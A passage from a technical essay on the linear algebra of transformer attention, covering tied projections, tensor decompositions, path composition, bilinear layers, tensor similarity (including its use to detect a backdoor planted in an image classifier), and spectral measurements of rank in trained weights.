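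The head that attends to the previous token has a similar problem. With RoPE and separate projections, the query matrix can include a rotation that cancels one step of RoPE's rotation, so the score peaks at the previous token. Tied projections can't apply this rotation to the queries alone, so among keys of equal length, no token can score higher than the current one. The causal mask, which Kayyam and colleagues argue already supplies the asymmetry that language models need, hides later tokens but still lets each token attend to itself.

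For tasks without a mask, they add a fixed encoding of the two positions to the attention map and combine its channels with learned weights. Since the combination is linear, the result is a multiple of the original map plus a term that depends only on position. This term could help a head find the previous token, but it cannot give the content part of the score the asymmetry that the induction head needs.

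### Keys equal to values

With $W_K = W_V$, the head has

$$W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top, \qquad W_{OV} = W_K W_O .$$

Neither tensor's maximal rank drops, but the key mode of one and the value mode of the other now use the same subspace. Changing the key basis also changes the value basis, so each head has one free invertible matrix instead of two. If the model applies RoPE to the keys but not the values, the keys' fixed rotation planes carry over to the values, and the shared change of basis has 64 free parameters per head instead of 4,096.

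Kayyam and colleagues attribute the good results of tying keys and values to the two occupying similar spaces. But both heads of the induction circuit need different information in their keys than in their values. The induction head matches on the previous token and copies the current one, and the earlier head matches on position and copies token identity. Each head can still work if it reserves some dimensions for matching and others for copying, with $W_Q$ ignoring the copying dimensions and $W_O$ ignoring the matching ones. The two sets must then share 64 dimensions, whereas an untied head has 64 for each. Comparing which of the shared dimensions $W_Q$ and $W_O$ use would show whether a trained head divides them this way or matches on the same information it copies.

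The tie also halves the key-value cache and can be combined with GQA. For $G$ key-value heads and $H$ query heads, Kayyam and colleagues give the total cache reduction as $1 - G/(2H)$, which is 87.5% when $G = 8$ and $H = 32$.

### Outputs equal to transposed values, and CRATE

If $W_O = W_V^\top$, then $W_{OV} = W_V W_V^\top$. The head writes to the same subspace that it reads from, and the matrix is again symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. The head can't write the negative of what it reads, so it can't directly suppress a token by subtracting that token's vector. Copying a token is easier. If a model uses the same vectors to embed and predict tokens, as Klein and colleagues' Llama model does, writing back a token's vector raises that token's probability, which is the last step of induction.

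The constraint impairs the earlier head in the circuit more. This head has to read a token's identity from the "current" dimensions and write it to the "previous" dimensions of the next token. In a matrix without negative eigenvalues, an entry linking two directions can be nonzero only if each direction also maps to itself. So the head also writes the old token into the "current" dimensions of the new one, and the induction head later copies both tokens.

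The white-box transformer CRATE comes close to combining all of these ties. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, start from a goal for the representation: tokens should lie near a set of low-dimensional subspaces, with orthonormal bases $U_1, \dots, U_H$, and have few nonzero coordinates. They then derive layers as steps of an optimisation towards that goal. For a single noisy token $z$, written as a row, removing the noise gives approximately

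$$z' = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \pi_h\, z\, U_h U_h^\top, \qquad \pi_h = \underset{h}{\mathrm{softmax}} \left( \frac{\|z U_h\|^2}{2\sigma^2} \right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level. One matrix, $U_h$, takes the place of the query, key and value projections, and its transpose that of the output projection. The softmax here compares heads, since there is only one token. The layer for many tokens compares tokens within each head, and *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) confirms that its query, key and value matrices are identical.

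If we also tie the output matrix, as in the formula for one token, the QK and OV matrices of head $h$ both equal $U_h U_h^\top$, the projection onto the head's subspace. The two tensors are then equal, and heads differ only in their subspaces. All the nonzero singular values are 1, so an SVD can't single out any direction within a head's subspace. Each head moves a token towards similar tokens inside one subspace, which suits the compression goal better than it suits moving a label from one set of dimensions to another.

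Yu and colleagues call the architecture fully mathematically interpretable. The derivation explains why the layer has its form. But *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) makes clear that the subspaces themselves are learned by ordinary backpropagation, so finding out what a given subspace represents still requires empirical work.

### The tyings compared

The table uses $d = 2048$, $H = 32$ and $d_h = 64$. The counts of free numbers are totals for both tensors of a layer, without RoPE or biases, assuming full-rank factors.

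| Layer | $W_{QK}^h$ | Maximal rank, QK tensor | Maximal rank, OV tensor | Free numbers | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $W_Q^h W_K^{h\top}$ | (32, 2048, 2048) | (32, 2048, 2048) | 262,144 | QK and OV matrices of each head |
| GQA, 8 groups | $W_Q^h W_K^{g(h)\top}$ | (32, 2048, 512) | (32, 512, 2048) | 65,536 | query and output matrices within a group |
| MQA | $W_Q^h W_K^\top$ | (32, 2048, 64) | (32, 64, 2048) | 8,192 | query and output matrices of all heads |
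| MLA, latent widths 128 | $P_Q U_Q^h U_K^{h\top} P_{KV}^\top$ | (32, 128, 128) | (32, 128, 2048) | 294,912 | head matrices in shared latent coordinates |
| Collaborative, $R = 512$ | $A\,\mathrm{diag}(m_h) B^\top$ | (32, 512, 512) | (32, 2048, 2048) | 132,096 | single query-key columns and their weights |
| Tucker, core $32 \times 128 \times 128$ | $A\, C_h B^\top$ | (32, 128, 128) | (32, 128, 128) | 67,584 | shared subspaces and whole products |
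| Talking-heads, 32 of each | $\sum_k \Lambda_{kh} W_Q^k W_K^{k\top}$ | (32, 2048, 2048) | (32, 2048, 2048) | 262,208 | mixed matrices, then the blocks |
| Queries = keys | $W_K^h W_K^{h\top}$ | (32, 2048, 2048) | (32, 2048, 2048) | 195,584 | eigenvectors and key lengths |
| Keys = values | $W_Q^h W_K^{h\top}$ | (32, 2048, 2048) | (32, 2048, 2048) | 131,072 | key dimensions used by $W_Q$ and by $W_O$ |
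| Output = transposed value | $W_Q^h W_K^{h\top}$ | (32, 2048, 2048) | (32, 2048, 2048) | 195,584 | eigenvectors of the OV matrix |
| All four tied | $W_K^h W_K^{h\top}$ | (32, 2048, 2048) | the same tensor | 64,512 | one subspace per head, with its eigenvalues |

### Factoring activations instead of weights

Tensor Product Attention does not fit in the table, because it has no fixed QK tensor. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need*, factor the queries, keys and values of each token. The keys of token $j$ for all heads form an $H \times d_h$ matrix, which the layer builds from $R_K$ outer products:

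$$K_j = \frac{1}{R_K} \sum_{r=1}^{R_K} a_r(x_j) \circ b_r(x_j).$$

The vector $a_r(x_j)$ has one entry per head, and $b_r(x_j)$ has $d_h$ entries. Both are linear functions of the residual vector, so their product is quadratic in that vector. Queries and values have the same form.

With $R_K = 1$, all heads use the same key direction for a token, as in MQA, but each head scales it by its own coefficient, which depends on the token and can be negative. The layer needs to store only the factors, which take $2 \times (32 + 64) = 192$ numbers per token at the Llama sizes if the values also have rank 1. RoPE rotates the $b$ vectors and leaves the $a$ vectors unchanged.

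Zhang and colleagues show that standard attention, GQA and MQA are the cases in which the head vectors $a_r$ are constants. For MQA there is one vector of ones, for GQA one vector per group that marks its members, and for standard attention one unit vector per head. In all of these the keys are linear in $x_j$ and the QK tensor exists. If $a_r$ depends on the token, the score of head $h$ becomes

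$$s_{ij}^h = (x_i \otimes x_i)\, T_h\, (x_j \otimes x_j)^\top ,$$

where $x \otimes x$ lists all $d^2$ products of two coordinates of $x$, and $T_h$ is a $d^2 \times d^2$ matrix. Doubling the vector that enters the key projection quadruples the score, and reversing its sign has no effect. No $d \times d$ matrix behaves like this.

The values change too, becoming quadratic in the tokens, so what a head writes about one feature can depend on which other features the token has. In the other layers, the output is linear in the tokens once we hold the attention weights constant, which lets us trace a path through several heads by multiplying their OV matrices. Here, a reader could still examine the weights that produce $a_r$ to see which features strengthen or reverse a head's keys, but getting a matrix for a head requires choosing a text and fixing the factors at the values they take there.

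## Where the algebra stops: softmax, normalisation and several layers

An ordinary layer, unlike one that uses Tensor Product Attention, has a fixed QK tensor and a fixed OV tensor. But no single tensor describes the whole layer, and no fixed tensor describes the model. The softmax, the normalisation steps and the MLP layers each prevent such a description.

### Why one layer needs two tensors

Doubling a head's QK matrix and halving its OV matrix leaves any product of the two unchanged, so a merged tensor would not show the change. The layer's output still changes, because the softmax comes between the two matrices and depends on the scale of the scores. If two tokens are visible and their scores are 0 and 1.1, doubling the scores moves the attention weights from about 0.25 and 0.75 to 0.10 and 0.90, while halving the OV matrix halves the head's output per unit of attention.

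Without the softmax, the scores themselves serve as attention weights, and the output becomes

$$y_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{j \le i} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \left(x_i W_{QK}^h x_j^\top\right) x_j W_{OV}^h .$$

Everything learned in this formula fits into one fourth-order tensor:

$$\mathcal{F}_{pqrs} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} (W_{QK}^h)_{pq}\, (W_{OV}^h)_{rs}, \qquad y_{is} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{j \le i} \sum_{p,q,r} x_{ip}\, x_{jq}\, x_{jr}\, \mathcal{F}_{pqrs} .$$

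At the size of GPT-2 small, $\mathcal{F}$ has $768^4$ entries, about 348 billion. The head index has disappeared, because the formula sums over it.

### Heads without a softmax

Since only the sum matters, we can try to mix the heads. Take any invertible $H \times H$ matrix $S$ and define

$$\widetilde{W}_{QK}^h = \sum_k S_{hk}\, W_{QK}^k, \qquad \widetilde{W}_{OV}^h = \sum_k (S^{-1})_{kh}\, W_{OV}^k .$$

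The two changes cancel in $\mathcal{F}$, just as $G$ and its inverse cancel inside a head. For two heads, one such mixture pairs $W_{QK}^1 + W_{QK}^2$ with $\tfrac12(W_{OV}^1 + W_{OV}^2)$, and $W_{QK}^1 - W_{QK}^2$ with $\tfrac12(W_{OV}^1 - W_{OV}^2)$. The layer computes the same function, but neither new head has the same attention pattern as either old head.

The width of the heads rules this out. A head of width 2 cannot have a QK matrix of rank above 2, but in the $d = 4$ example the sum and the difference of the two QK matrices both have rank 4. In general, if the wide query and key matrices have independent columns, a combination of $m$ heads has rank $m d_h$, so only multiples of a single head have a rank low enough for the original width. If the OV matrices are also linearly independent, $\mathcal{F}$ determines the heads up to order and one scale factor each. The argument resembles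 the one for block-term uniqueness.

Each head is a separate unit because it has its own softmax and because its width $d_h$ is smaller than the model width $d$. Without the softmax, only the smaller width keeps the heads separate, and if $d_h = d$ they can mix freely.

This matters for ordinary models too, because the softmax is almost linear when the scores are small. With $n$ visible tokens, the attention weights are then close to $(1 + s_{ij} - \bar{s}_i)/n$, where $\bar{s}_i$ is the average score, and mixtures in which each row of $S$ adds up to one leave the layer's output nearly unchanged. Heads that spread their attention almost evenly are therefore less distinct in their behaviour than heads that concentrate it on a few tokens.

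The function computed by a softmax-free layer also doesn't fully determine $\mathcal{F}$. The attended token $x_j$ enters the formula twice, once for matching and once for copying, so swapping the indices $q$ and $r$ leaves the output unchanged. For example, a head of width one with query vector $a$, key vector $b$, value vector $c$ and output vector $g$ produces $(x_i a)(x_j b)(x_j c)\, g^\top$, and swapping $b$ and $c$ gives the same result. The softmax separates the two roles because it is applied to the score but not to the value.

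### Composition across layers

A later layer reads the residual stream after earlier heads have added to it. If $A^h$ is the $N \times N$ matrix of attention weights of an earlier head $h$, the later layer receives

$$X' = X + \sum_h A^h X\, W_{OV}^h .$$

Elhage and colleagues substitute this into the later head and multiply out, so that each term describes one path through the model. For a later head $g$, the output expands into

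$$A^g X' W_{OV}^g = A^g X\, W_{OV}^g + \sum_h (A^g A^h)\, X\, (W_{OV}^h W_{OV}^g).$$

Each term in the sum has the form of a head, with attention pattern $A^g A^h$ and OV matrix $W_{OV}^h W_{OV}^g$. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" calls this a virtual attention head and the mechanism V-composition. If $h$ and $g$ both attend to the previous token, the virtual head moves information two tokens forward.

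The scores of head $g$ expand into four kinds of term, here before scaling:

$$\begin{aligned} X' W_{QK}^g X'^\top = {}& X W_{QK}^g X^\top + \sum_h A^h X \left(W_{OV}^h W_{QK}^g\right) X^\top + \sum_h X \left(W_{QK}^g W_{OV}^{h\top}\right) X^\top A^{h\top} \\ &+ \sum_{h,h'} A^h X \left(W_{OV}^h W_{QK}^g W_{OV}^{h'\top}\right) X^\top A^{h'\top} . \end{aligned}$$

An earlier head affects the query in the term with $W_{OV}^h W_{QK}^g$ (Q-composition) and the key in the term with $W_{QK}^g W_{OV}^{h\top}$ (K-composition). In the final sum, earlier heads affect both. The induction circuit relies on K-composition. $A^h$ moves each token's identity one place forward, and $W_{QK}^g W_{OV}^{h\top}$ compares that identity with the current token.

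These matrix products don't depend on the arbitrary bases inside the heads, so it makes sense to study them. The full expansion is exact only for fixed attention patterns, because $A^h$ itself depends on the text. To apply it, Elhage and colleagues run the model once, record every pattern, and run it again with those patterns frozen. The output of an attention-only model is then linear in the tokens, if we ignore normalisation. If we change a word, the patterns change and we have to record them again. The weights alone therefore show which paths exist and what each could carry, but what a path does carry depends on the text.

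The number of paths grows quickly with depth. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. If a value path can pass through one head in each layer or skip the layer, there are $13^{12}$ paths, about 23 trillion. Elhage and colleagues measure the effect of paths by length, without listing them. They rerun the model with frozen attention patterns and with head outputs saved from earlier runs, which cuts off all value paths above a chosen length, and record how the loss changes. Virtual heads made only a small difference in their two-layer model, though they suspect these heads matter more in larger models.

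### What normalisation and MLP layers add

One can fold all of layer normalisation into the neighbouring weights except the division by each residual vector's standard deviation. This division multiplies the whole vector by a single scale factor, changing its length but not its direction. Inside a head, the attending token's scale factor sharpens or flattens all of its attention weights. An attended token's scale factor scales its score with every token that attends to it.

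Layer normalisation's scaling factors multiply a path's contribution. These factors vary by token and layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that this makes paths through different layers hard to compare, and suggest training with batch normalisation instead, which uses fixed averages after training and can be folded completely into the weights.

MLP layers are a bigger obstacle. Such a layer multiplies the residual vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as GeLU to each resulting number (a neuron), and multiplies the result by another matrix. The path expansion works up to the neurons and again from the neurons onwards, but it can't continue through the nonlinear function, which can't be written as a matrix product. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads read from them or write to them. Elhage and colleagues therefore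 expected attention-only analysis to explain less than the remaining third of the parameters.

### A tensor for each text

If freezing the attention patterns makes attention linear, we can freeze everything else that is not linear as well. Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, do this for the entire transformer. They run the model on a text and record three kinds of numbers: the attention weights, the standard deviations in the normalisation steps, and, for each neuron, the ratio of its output to its input. With these held constant, every part of the model is a linear map plus a constant. An attention layer, for example, becomes

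$$\mathcal{A}_{is,jr} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{ij}^h\, (W_{OV}^h)_{rs},$$

which gives the effect of coordinate $r$ of token $j$ on coordinate $s$ of token $i$. Adding the identity for each residual connection and multiplying the maps in order gives one fourth-order tensor for the whole model.

This tensor has the same form as $\mathcal{F}$, with recorded attention weights in place of the QK matrices. The same mixing of heads therefore leaves it unchanged, and the QK matrices affect it only through the attention patterns they produced on that text. It describes what the model did with one input and does not show the individual heads.

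It is also very large, with about 9.7 billion entries for 128 tokens and $d = 768$, so Atad and colleagues compute only the part for one output token. To test it, they reduce it to one relevance score per input token, mask the highest-scoring tokens first, and measure how far the model's final hidden vector moves. A larger area under the resulting curve means that the highest-scoring tokens matter more.

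| Model | Best tensor score | Best score from combining attention maps |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base (images) | above 0.82 | below 0.6 |
| BERT-Base (film reviews) | above 0.158 | below 0.09 |
| Gemma3-270M, trained to classify sentiment | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| Pythia-1B (next-token prediction) | 3.708 | 3.708 |
| Pico-570M (next-token prediction) | 0.223 | 0.225 |
| Phi-1.5 (next-token prediction) | 0.892 | 0.934 |

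The advantage is clear for classifiers but disappears for models that predict the next token, where an average over heads and layers works as well or better. Atad and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction depends mostly on nearby words, which would make masking tests less informative.

In another experiment they averaged the tensors from three examples of a relation, such as the one between "teacher" and "school", and applied the average to new subjects. For most relations, this reproduced Pythia-1B's answer more often than an earlier linear method did. For some, such as the typical age of people in an occupation, both methods performed close to chance.

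The paper also bounds the tensor's error when the input changes slightly, but the bound is weak. If $\mathcal{T}_X$ is the linear part for input $X$ and $f$ is the model, the error at $X + \epsilon$ is at most

$$\|\mathcal{T}_X\|\,\|\epsilon\| + \|f(X+\epsilon) - f(X)\| .$$

Predicting no change at all would give an error equal to the last term alone. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect the tensor to follow the model's response to a new input. The evidence that it does comes from the experiments, which cover models of up to about one billion parameters.

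### Bilinear MLPs

The other way past the barrier is to change the architecture so that no step needs freezing. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed MLP layers without a curved function. A bilinear layer computes two linear maps of the input and multiplies the results neuron by neuron:

$$f(x) = \sum_m (x\, l_m)(x\, r_m)\, o_m^\top .$$

This is a third-order tensor in CP form, with one term $l_m \circ r_m \circ o_m$ per neuron. Sharkey showed how to add it to the framework of Elhage and colleagues. Many current language models use a similar layer, SwiGLU, which passes one of the two factors through a nonlinear function before multiplying them.

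Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how to read such a layer. Choose an output direction $u$. The layer's output along $u$ is $x Q x^\top$ for some $d \times d$ matrix $Q$, and since both sides contain the same $x$, only the symmetric part of $Q$ counts. An eigendecomposition then gives

$$x Q x^\top = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (x v_i)^2 ,$$

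a sum of separate detectors $v_i$ with no cross terms. For instance, the product $x_1 x_2$, which is large only if both inputs are, equals $\tfrac14 (x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac14 (x_1 - x_2)^2$. An "and" rule therefore shows up as one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size.

Pearce and colleagues found almost exactly this in a six-layer bilinear transformer trained on simple children's stories. One output feature becomes active on words such as "not" when they reverse a negative sentiment. Its matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, and its largest entries link negation features with negative-sentiment features. The two corresponding eigenvectors alone predict the feature's activity with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active. They chose this circuit as a good example, but two eigenvectors are also enough for 69% of output features to reach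 a correlation above 0.75 when active.

On images of handwritten digits, the leading eigenvectors resemble pen strokes and are similar across independently trained models, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Without running the model, Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to construct image masks that cause misclassification.

These analyses still need an output direction to start from. For digits, the ten classes supply it. For the language model, it came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to describe each activation with a few features, so the result doesn't come from the weights alone. The eigenvectors are also always perpendicular, so they can mix features that are not perpendicular. The SVD of a QK matrix has the same problem.

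Stacking bilinear layers gives a larger polynomial. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) decomposes the whole stack at once to find the directions at each layer that matter for the final output. In a three-layer classifier of house-number photographs with hidden width 256, removing about 70% of the dimensions did not reduce accuracy. An SVD of each layer by itself gave effective dimensions of 83 to 229 at different depths, while the decomposition of the whole network gave 2 to 13. Most of the apparent structure in a single layer therefore had little effect on the network's output. A rank measured on one attention layer could similarly overstate how many dimensions matter for the output.

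### Bilinear attention and its cost

To turn a whole transformer into a fixed tensor, one also has to replace the softmax. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, give each head two QK matrices and use the product of the two scores as the attention weight:

$$a_{ij}^h = \left(x_i W_{QK,1}^h\, x_j^\top\right)\left(x_i W_{QK,2}^h\, x_j^\top\right).$$

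With the value included, the layer is a polynomial of degree 5. Its tensor is a sum over heads, where each term is the tensor product of two QK matrices and one OV matrix. We can treat each matrix as a long vector and apply Kruskal's condition. If the $H$ matrices in each of the three positions are linearly independent, the three k-ranks add up to $3H$, which is at least $2H + 2$ for two or more heads. The tensor then determines the heads even if they are not narrow, which is not true of $\mathcal{F}$. The layer's function may determine less than the tensor does, because the same token again fills several slots.

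Bilinear layers seem to reduce performance only modestly. Pearce and colleagues found that transformers with bilinear MLPs reach the same loss as standard ones for equal training time, and a slightly higher loss for equal data. Dooms and colleagues put the drop in data efficiency at 6%. Their image classifiers, with one to four layers, scored 83.8% to 86.5%, compared with 85.7% to 88.0% for ordinary networks. Informal training runs with language models of about 500 million parameters suggest that replacing both attention and MLPs with bilinear versions increases the data needed by about 4%, although the bilinear attention had about 10% more parameters. Nobody has shown how the gap changes at the scale of leading models.

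### Tensor similarity

Once two models are fixed tensors, we can measure the angle between them. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define tensor similarity as

$$\mathrm{sim}(\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{B}) = \frac{\langle \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{B} \rangle}{\|\mathcal{A}\|\,\|\mathcal{B}\|} ,$$

with an inner product that ignores any part of a tensor that cannot affect the output. They prove that the similarity is 1 exactly when one model's function is a positive multiple of the other's. The inner product equals the average inner product of the two models' outputs over normally distributed random inputs, and a layer-by-layer calculation finds it without building the full tensors.

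The measure is unaffected by the reparametrisations that make direct comparisons of weights unreliable. In the $d = 4$ example, head 1's query matrix and its copy rotated by 45 degrees have a cosine similarity of only 0.71, although the head's QK matrix is the same.

In the most informative experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted a backdoor in a house-number classifier by continuing its training on data in which 10% of the images contained a small black diamond and were labelled 9. The trigger then worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean images remained at 81%. For each similarity measure, they compared the average similarity between checkpoints that were both before or both after the change with the average between one checkpoint from before and one from after. A larger gap means that the measure detects the change more clearly.

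| Measure | Gap |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs works best, but only for someone who already knows the trigger. Tensor similarity needs no images. The figure for digit 9 depends on knowing which class to check, though checking all ten is easy.

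In a small model that learned modular addition, tensor similarity showed that the weights kept reorganising after accuracy on unseen sums had become perfect. The test closest to language used 101 checkpoints from training a two-layer model with bilinear attention on The Pile, a large text collection. Other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest, while tensor similarity showed several distinct periods. It is still unknown what changed between those periods, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is stronger for detecting changes than for attributing them to particular components.

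Random inputs are also very different from text. Two models that give the same outputs for every sentence can have a low similarity because they differ on vectors that no sentence produces. Detecting such differences is useful when looking for backdoors, but less useful for checking whether two heads do the same job in practice. We can use the measure to test whether two proposed parts are equivalent, but not to decide how to divide a model into parts.

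### Do the findings carry over to softmax models?

There are good reasons to think that some findings about bilinear MLP layers carry over to the MLP layers in ordinary models. A bilinear layer is a SwiGLU layer without the Swish activation, and Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, report that TinyLlama-1.1B, an ordinary language model, can be fine-tuned into bilinear variants. If brief fine-tuning is enough, the original and converted models probably share much of their structure, although the fine-tuning could also rearrange it.

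Attention changes more. Softmax weights are positive and add up to one, so raising one token's weight lowers the others, while bilinear weights can be negative and have no fixed total. Selecting a single token is also harder with bilinear attention. If one token has a score of 10 and a thousand others have a score of 1, softmax gives the one token 89% of the attention. A bilinear head multiplies two scores, so if both take these values, the weights are 100 for the one token and 1,000 for the rest together, and the one token gets 9% of the total. Both of its scores would have to be about 90 for it to reach 89%. Bilinear attention patterns also have rank at most $d_h^2$ before masking, a limit that softmax patterns don't have. An induction head has to pick out one earlier token among many, so a bilinear model may well implement induction differently, or divide the work differently among its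 heads.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues concede that their method excludes most leading architectures. They argue that tensor models would be worth studying even if they never matched standard ones, as test beds that are complex enough to be interesting but can still be analysed exactly. They add that evidence increasingly suggests such models are comparable to standard ones. The test-bed argument is stronger for negative results. If a way of finding parts fails on a model whose weights can all be analysed algebraically, it is unlikely to succeed on a softmax model, but if it succeeds, it may still fail on a softmax model.

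Little work of either kind exists. In an August 2026 survey, Tarasov and colleagues rank interpretability as the second least developed use of tensor methods for language models, after tokenization. They count three substantive works: bilinear MLPs, TensorLens, and PolySAE, which adds products of features to sparse autoencoders. None of them decomposes the QK or OV tensor of a trained softmax model.

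## Measurements of rank in trained weights

A layer's architecture limits the ranks of its tensors, but training may leave the weights close to a tensor of much lower rank. Computing exact ranks can't show this, because the singular values of trained weights are almost never exactly zero. Researchers therefore look at the spectrum, the list of singular values from largest to smallest, and count how many it takes to make up most of the energy, the sum of all the squared singular values. If a few are enough, a low-rank matrix closely approximates the original. Such a spectrum can have several causes, and only some of them involve sharing between heads.

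### BERT-base and the sum over heads

In 2020, Cordonnier and colleagues plotted these curves for BERT-base, a text encoder with 12 heads of width 64. The QK matrices of single heads were not low rank on average, but a third of the 768 dimensions captured almost all the energy in the product of the wide query matrix and the transposed wide key matrix. They concluded that heads learn to use the same subspaces even though they operate independently.

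This product, $\overline{W}_Q \overline{W}_K^\top$, is the sum of the layer's QK matrices, so it discards the head index. Suppose head 1 of the $d = 4$ example keeps its QK matrix, $e_1 e_2^\top + e_2 e_3^\top$, and head 2 has the negative of that matrix. Each head then gives high scores to the tokens that the other scores low, but the sum is zero, so neither head can be detected from its spectrum.

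The sum can also look low rank when the heads share no query or key directions. In the original example, the two heads use perpendicular query directions and perpendicular key directions, and the sum has singular values 1, 1, 1 and 1. If we multiply head 1's queries by 3, the singular values become 3, 3, 1 and 1. Half the dimensions then hold 90% of the energy, although each head still uses the same subspaces.

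### What random weights look like

Even untrained weights have a decaying spectrum. In a large square matrix of independent normal entries, the top third of the singular values holds about 74% of the energy. In the product of two such matrices, it holds about 87%, because multiplication makes the singular values more uneven. For BERT's $768 \times 768$ products, the top third is 256 directions, and only the share of energy they hold above 87% can be evidence of training.

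A random single head has singular values much closer in size than those of a random sum of heads, because the 64 columns of a random $768 \times 64$ matrix are nearly perpendicular. In a random QK matrix built from two such matrices, it takes about 52 of the 64 directions to reach 90% of the energy. Much of the difference between BERT's single heads and their sum would therefore appear in an untrained model.

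In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the weights of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with a random baseline, the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the range and distribution of singular values for a large random matrix. In all three models, the query matrices had large singular values well outside the random range, while the attention-output matrices stayed much closer to it. In the layers they examined in detail, the singular vectors of the outlying values tended to line up with the main directions of variation in the layer's input. The smallest singular values can matter too, since Llama's key and value matrices have some below the random range whose singular vectors also line up with the inputs.

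These spectra describe single weight matrices, and a change of basis inside a head can make the query spectrum steeper and the key spectrum flatter without changing any attention score. Their departure from randomness is still evidence about training, but differences in query spectra between models could partly reflect the arbitrary bases of their heads.

The choice of cut-off also affects how many singular values count as outliers. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, counted outliers in 11 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They estimated the noise level from the median, which for a square matrix puts the standard cut-off at twice the median squared singular value. About 31% of the singular values of a purely random square matrix exceed that cut-off. In LLaMA-2-7B, the figures are 37% for the query matrices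 and 34% for the value matrices, so most of these "outliers" can be explained without training.

Setting all outliers to zero in Mistral-7B lowered its score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, from 81% to 26%, close to chance. But the outliers hold 75% to 88% of the energy of the query, key and output matrices, and removing that much would probably ruin the model whether or not the cut-off separates signal from noise. In LLaMA-3-8B, removing just 7,013 singular values below the cut-off from the value matrices reduced accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66% to 25%.

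### GPT-2, mode by mode

Klein and colleagues avoided the sum over heads by flattening the tensors themselves. They trained models of GPT-2's size from scratch on web text, using standard attention, GQA, MLA and their own Tucker Attention. For each mode of the QK and OV tensors they plotted the normalised singular values and their spread over the twelve layers. They report three findings:

- With standard attention, the spectrum decays in a similar way across modes. GQA and MLA nevertheless leave the output mode uncompressed.
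- GQA shares keys and values between heads, but any low-rank structure in the head mode disappears once the query and output matrices are multiplied in.
- MLA has about as much low-rank structure in the head mode as Tucker Attention with a head rank of 8, but its design can't use this to save parameters.

The measurements include no random baseline. For random weights of GPT-2's shape, the top third of the singular values in the query-mode flattening holds about three quarters of the energy, and the same is true of the key, value and output modes because the underlying matrices have the same shape. An untrained layer would therefore also show similar decay across these modes, so the relevant measure is how much more steeply the singular values decay in trained weights than in random ones.

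The GQA result also follows largely from the algebra. When both heads in the $d = 4$ example use the same keys, their QK matrices have ones in different rows, so the entrywise inner product of the matrices is zero and both head-mode singular values are $\sqrt2$. Sharing keys therefore leaves the head mode at full rank unless the queries are similar too. With random queries at GPT-2's size, the cosine between the QK matrices of two heads that share a key matrix is typically about 0.005.

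The decay in MLA's head mode is more informative. The random baseline there is nearly flat, so the decay probably comes from training, but it doesn't show whether the heads overlap.

### Unequal heads and overlapping heads

If the rows of the head-mode flattening are perpendicular, its singular values are simply their lengths, which are the norms of the QK matrices. Two perpendicular heads with norms 3 and 1 therefore have singular values 3 and 1. Now take two heads of equal norm $n$ whose QK matrices have a cosine of 0.8. Their singular values are

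$$n\sqrt{1 + 0.8} \approx 1.34\,n \qquad \text{and} \qquad n\sqrt{1 - 0.8} \approx 0.45\,n,$$

which are also in the ratio 3 to 1. After normalisation the two spectra are identical, although the heads in the first pair have nothing in common and those in the second are largely redundant.

Dividing each QK matrix by its norm before flattening removes the ambiguity. O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues did this in *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) for models with 2.5 billion parameters and 18 heads per layer. They computed the cosine between every pair of QK matrices in a layer and summarised the $18 \times 18$ table by its effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues after scaling them to sum to one. The effective rank is 18 if all the heads are perpendicular to each other and 1 if they are all the same.

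| Attention | Effective rank, share of 18 | After subtracting the average head |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| GQA, 6 key-value heads | 95.4% | 91.7% |
| MLA | 92.7% | 91.6% |
| MQA | 86.2% | 91.0% |

For standard attention, 98.9% corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.04 between two heads. This is far higher than random weights would give, but far too low for the heads to be redundant copies. If the GPT-2 models are similar, any decay in the head mode of standard attention would come mostly from unequal norms. The 94.0% does not indicate redundancy either, because subtracting the average head always removes one dimension, so 18 heads can reach at most 17/18, or 94.4%.

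MQA is the only design whose figure rises when the average is subtracted. O'Neill and colleagues' explanation is that sharing keys creates a strong common direction, and the heads' queries become more diverse to compensate. But sharing keys doesn't create a common direction by itself, since the QK matrices would be almost perpendicular if the queries were unrelated. The trained query matrices must also have a part in common.

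The models in this experiment normalise each query and key after projection, so the norm of a QK matrix has no effect on attention scores. In an ordinary model, a larger norm makes attention sharper, so dividing by the norms discards a real difference between heads, although it is right for measuring overlap.

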